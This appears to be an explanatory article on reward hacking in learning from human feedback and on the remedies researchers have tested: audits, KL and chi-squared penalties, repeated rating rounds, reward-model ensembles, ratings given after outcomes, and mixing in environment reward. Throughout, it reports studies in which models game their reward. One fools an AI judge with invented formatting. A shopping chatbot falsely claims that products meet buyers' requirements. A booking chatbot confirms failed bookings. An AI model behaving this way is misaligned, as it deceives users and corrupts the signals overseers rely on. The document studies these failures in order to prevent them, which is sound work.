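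Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of what an audit can catch. They trained small language models on school mathematics problems, using scores from another language model, the judge, as the reward. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on withheld problems peaked early. The trained model had learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. A larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when trained in the same way.

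Breaking success down by type of task also helps. In another experiment by the same researchers, which used a programmed rule to reward correct answers, accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems rose by about 1 point after the first 250 training steps but fell by 1 to 2 points in the other four groups.

### A worked audit

The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. A team samples 200 rated episodes from before training and 200 from after it.

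| | Before | After | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 70% | 85% | +15 points | 4.1 points |
| Checked success | 62% | 60% | −2 points | 4.9 points |
| Gap | 8 points | 25 points | +17 points | about 6.4 points or less |

For a change between two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n episodes, the standard error is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error of the change in ratings is √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.041. The rise of 15 points is more than three and a half times this, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The fall in success is less than half its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 8, so the team cannot tell whether the agent got worse, stayed the same or improved a little.

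The gap has grown by 17 points. The standard error of that growth would be 6.4 points if ratings and success were unrelated, and it is smaller if successful episodes tend to get better ratings. So the gap has clearly grown, even though the change in success isn't clear.

The counts also give a minimum for how many failures people approved. After training, 170 episodes had positive ratings but only 120 succeeded, so raters approved at least 50 failures. Before training, the minimum was 16. Someone should read those failures, because the right remedy depends on whether the raters lacked information, judged too early or were tricked.

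The team would need about 9,300 episodes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point fall in success. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent audits have a 64% chance of producing at least one, so it is worth repeating a doubtful audit on new episodes before discarding a week of training.

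### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The usual remedy for language models is to penalise change. During training, the reward for an answer becomes

predicted rating − β × log(present probability of the answer / its probability under the starting model)

If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the method a KL penalty.

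Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why this can work. A proxy usually looks sensible because it correlates with true reward when behaviour is ordinary. For instance, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed in a traffic simulator learns to block the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do, and the correlation no longer holds.

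They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If the proxy's correlation with true reward is r under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's current states and actions differ from those at the start. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² = 1, true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4 for the same rise in the proxy, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

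Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. For an action that has become 100 times as likely, the KL term is about 5 and the chi-squared term about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations an agent reaches, instead of only its choices in each one. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting policy in each choice, giving slightly less insulin at every step, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

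| True reward (higher is better) | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The language model writes a single reply, so penalising its actions and penalising its states are equivalent. These results are somewhat biased in the remedy's favour, because the researchers report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who has only ratings would need audits to find that strength. None of the four tasks used live ratings from people.

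Other evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it worked much like stopping training early, and gave no better result for a given amount of change in the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights on a model trained to maximise an AI judge's scores and found similar reward hacking with all of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction.

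The penalty can also hold back good learning. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of good and bad answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the method needs a good starting policy. A chatbot has one, but if a Tetris agent's weights all start at zero, a penalty would only keep it close to random play.

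Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. This steers the model towards policies whose reward barely changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The theory is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. For the model whose accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, a KL penalty gave an accuracy of 55.5% and the gradient penalty gave 67.8%. The gradient penalty added only about a tenth of a second to training steps that took over seven seconds. But it doesn't protect against broad errors in the reward, and if people reliably like flattery, the reward for flattery may be broad and flat.

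### Collecting new ratings as the agent changes

A reward model learns from ratings of the agent's old behaviour, but training then changes that behaviour. Designers can close this gap by asking people to rate what the agent does now, retraining the reward model on those ratings, and then continuing to train the agent. Live training with TAMER does this automatically, because the trainer is always rating the current agent.

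Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a small language model, with 1,000 instructions in each. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters, so they could see exactly when the policy's scores diverged from the "true" preferences. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds.

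Pooling the data from every round worked far better than the alternatives, although training the reward model then takes more compute each round. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was safer, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This suggests that a team whose audit goes badly should go back further than the last saved version.

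Human time is the main expense. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds effective but expensive and time-consuming. Designers can use that time more carefully. When ratings are collected during training, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes asking for them often at first and less often later, and drawing clips from the 50 most recent runs. Some of those clips come from runs that the reward model scores highly, where an overestimate does the most harm. In contrast to four large rounds, the algorithms in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) can adjust the policy after every 64 prompts, though there too a simulator supplied the feedback.

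In all these schemes, the new ratings contain the raters' errors. Wolf and colleagues used a simulated rater that was correct by definition, so their experiment shows only the best case, in which the ratings have no errors.

### Distrusting the reward model where it is unsure

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same ratings, each from a different random start. They tend to agree on familiar behaviour and disagree on behaviour that nobody has rated. For example, suppose five models score two answers:

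| | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Strange answer | 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2.8 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average score across the models chooses the strange answer, while one that maximises the lowest score chooses the familiar answer, because a high score from only one model doesn't raise the lowest score.

Wolf and colleagues tried both averaging the scores and taking the lowest score, using the reward models from successive rounds. They included the lowest-score rule because averaging had helped only a little in earlier work. Running every model on every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a single model made by averaging the others' weights. None of these methods removed over-optimisation by the fourth round.

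*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a way to score answers cautiously with a single reward model. It subtracts a penalty that grows as an answer's internal features move away from those typical of the starting model's answers, especially in directions where those answers rarely varied. This resembles a limit on policy change and has a similar drawback, since it can penalise an excellent new answer as much as a nonsensical one.

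Designers can also use disagreement between reward models to choose what to ask people about. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that sent people the clips on which its reward models disagreed most. But models trained on the same misleading ratings will give closely matching scores even when those scores are wrong. If every user whose booking failed gave a thumbs up, five reward models would all learn to reward the false confirmation.

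### Rating after the outcome is known

A person who rates a conversation as it ends is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the agent can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ratings given after the outcome instead.

Their chatbot advised shoppers on three versions of a product. It could see a table of prices and features that the shoppers couldn't. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying one without 8K. If she bought one with 8K, her score was the lowest price among suitable models divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable model was available for $800 scored 0.8. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training.

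With immediate ratings, satisfaction climbed throughout training while the shoppers' true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw that outcome before judging. Satisfaction and true score then rose together.

The simulation can be useful even if its outcomes are sometimes wrong. It doesn't take into account what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

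Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good before people saw the outcome, so a company that compared them by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people did (p = 0.47).

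This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies so far, because real people made the choices and the researchers knew the right answers. But a television's resolution is easy to look up after the sale, whereas the transplant patient who skips a dose may wait months for the result. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. Also, people in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they had no new reason to give a lower rating to a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

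In the MONA experiments, reward hacking returned when approval was based on measured results. This is compatible with the shopping chatbot finding because the agent in MONA's loan task could pass hidden information to the model that produced the result, whereas a shopping chatbot cannot change what a television does. Waiting for the outcome before rating is safe to the extent that the agent can't tamper with the outcome.

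### Giving raters better information

Sometimes the outcome already exists but the rater can't see it. Showing users the booking tool's error message would make it hard for a chatbot to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The alarm that sounded when the robot Nexi's cameras lost sight of the object was a very simple form of this kind of help.

Liang and colleagues offer some evidence that giving raters more information helps. They compared partial hindsight, in which the rater sees some of the results, with full hindsight, in which the rater sees everything relevant. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true score, and full hindsight aligned the two.

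Reading logs and testing code take time, and a product's users have little reason to do either, so this remedy suits paid raters better. An AI assistant could do some of the reading, but it may also miss faults, as the veto model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment did, so it needs auditing too.

### Bringing back the environment reward

If the environment has a programmed reward, the agent can use it to correct the trainer's mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described human reward as flawed but rich in information, and environment reward as flawless but with little information. Environment reward is flawless here only because they let it define the task, and a badly written one is also just a proxy for what its designer wants.

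Knox and Stone took reward models Ĥ from two people who had trained TAMER agents in Mountain Car, one typical and the other the best of 19, and tried eight ways of using each model to guide Sarsa(λ), which learns action values Q from the environment reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) studied the four that did well enough to pursue further, and added the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

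| Method | What the trainer's model changes |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to the environment reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to Q, both when choosing and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action |
| Control sharing | Lets Ĥ choose the action with probability β |

Action biasing and control sharing worked best in both tasks. They earned more task reward than Sarsa(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, both over the whole run and at the end. Reward shaping, the method researchers suggest most often, made no significant difference to pole balancing even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that the trainer's model should influence which actions the agent tries but not what it learns from the results.

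Action biasing gradually shifts control from the trainer's model to the agent's own learned values. Suppose the agent has learned that going left is worth −100 and going right −99, but the trainer's model gives left +1 and right −1. With β = 2, the totals are −98 and −101, so the agent goes left. In the 2010 experiments, β shrank by 2% after every episode. After 100 episodes it would be about 0.27 and the totals would be −99.73 and −99.27, so the agent would go right, even if the trainer had wrongly favoured left.

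Reward shaping can be made safe in another way. Bahrpeyma sets out the standard result that extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a fixed number for each state. With γ = 1, moving from a state with Φ = 2 to one with Φ = 5 earns +3, and going back costs 3. Every loop therefore adds up to zero, and no positive circuit can arise. Knox and Stone tried a version of this in 2010, taking Φ from the trainer's model, and it had the least influence of the eight. They suspected that people's ratings mostly show which action is better in a given state, and contain little about which states are good to be in.

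The 2012 study also let a trainer intervene while the agent was learning. Her influence grew in the situations she had recently rated and faded elsewhere. Agents with this help beat Sarsa(λ) in both tasks, but the trainer was one of the authors and each condition had only three runs. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) doubt that one method is best everywhere. They argue that steering actions directly works well only if the person makes few mistakes and has enough influence. Their algorithm tries all four methods and increasingly uses whichever earns the most environment reward.

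The evidence for newer combinations is weaker than it looks. Poole and Lee note that DQN-TAMER can keep learning after the person leaves, but that its designers tested it on synthetic feedback, which lacked the generosity and shifting standards of real trainers.

The trainer gives up some authority in exchange for these gains. A TAMER agent's only standard is her ratings, but in the combined systems the environment reward alone defines success, and the model of her ratings guides the agent only temporarily. If she would like the car to stop halfway up the hill, the agent will follow her preference for a while and then drive to the top. A person can keep a narrower kind of authority by blocking dangerous actions. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the blocked actions are used to train a classifier that stops similar ones later.

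### When ratings can be the only reward

Human reward alone is reasonable when the trainer can see the result and the agent can't fake it, as in Atari Bowling. It also suits goals that the trainer gets to define, such as how close Nexi should come to someone in conversation, where success is very nearly the same as the trainer's approval. The agent should be myopic or treat its task as continuing, because Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents often failed to reach the goal in the episodic maze. Mistakes should also do little harm and be easy to see, as when Cursor Tab makes a bad suggestion and the programmer can decline it.

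Training on ratings alone makes little sense when a trustworthy environment reward exists and final performance matters. In Mountain Car, agents that used both signals ended up performing better than agents that used only one. Ratings alone are also a bad choice when people must judge before they know the outcome, which left most of Liang and colleagues' shoppers with regrets, or when the agent can influence the opinions of the person rating it, as the simulated therapy chatbots did.

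Some work, such as advice whose effects take years to appear, is hard to check even for a sample of 200 episodes. An audit is then impossible, and rising ratings are weak grounds for further training. Wen and colleagues needed the right answers to tell that their models had become more convincing but not much more correct.
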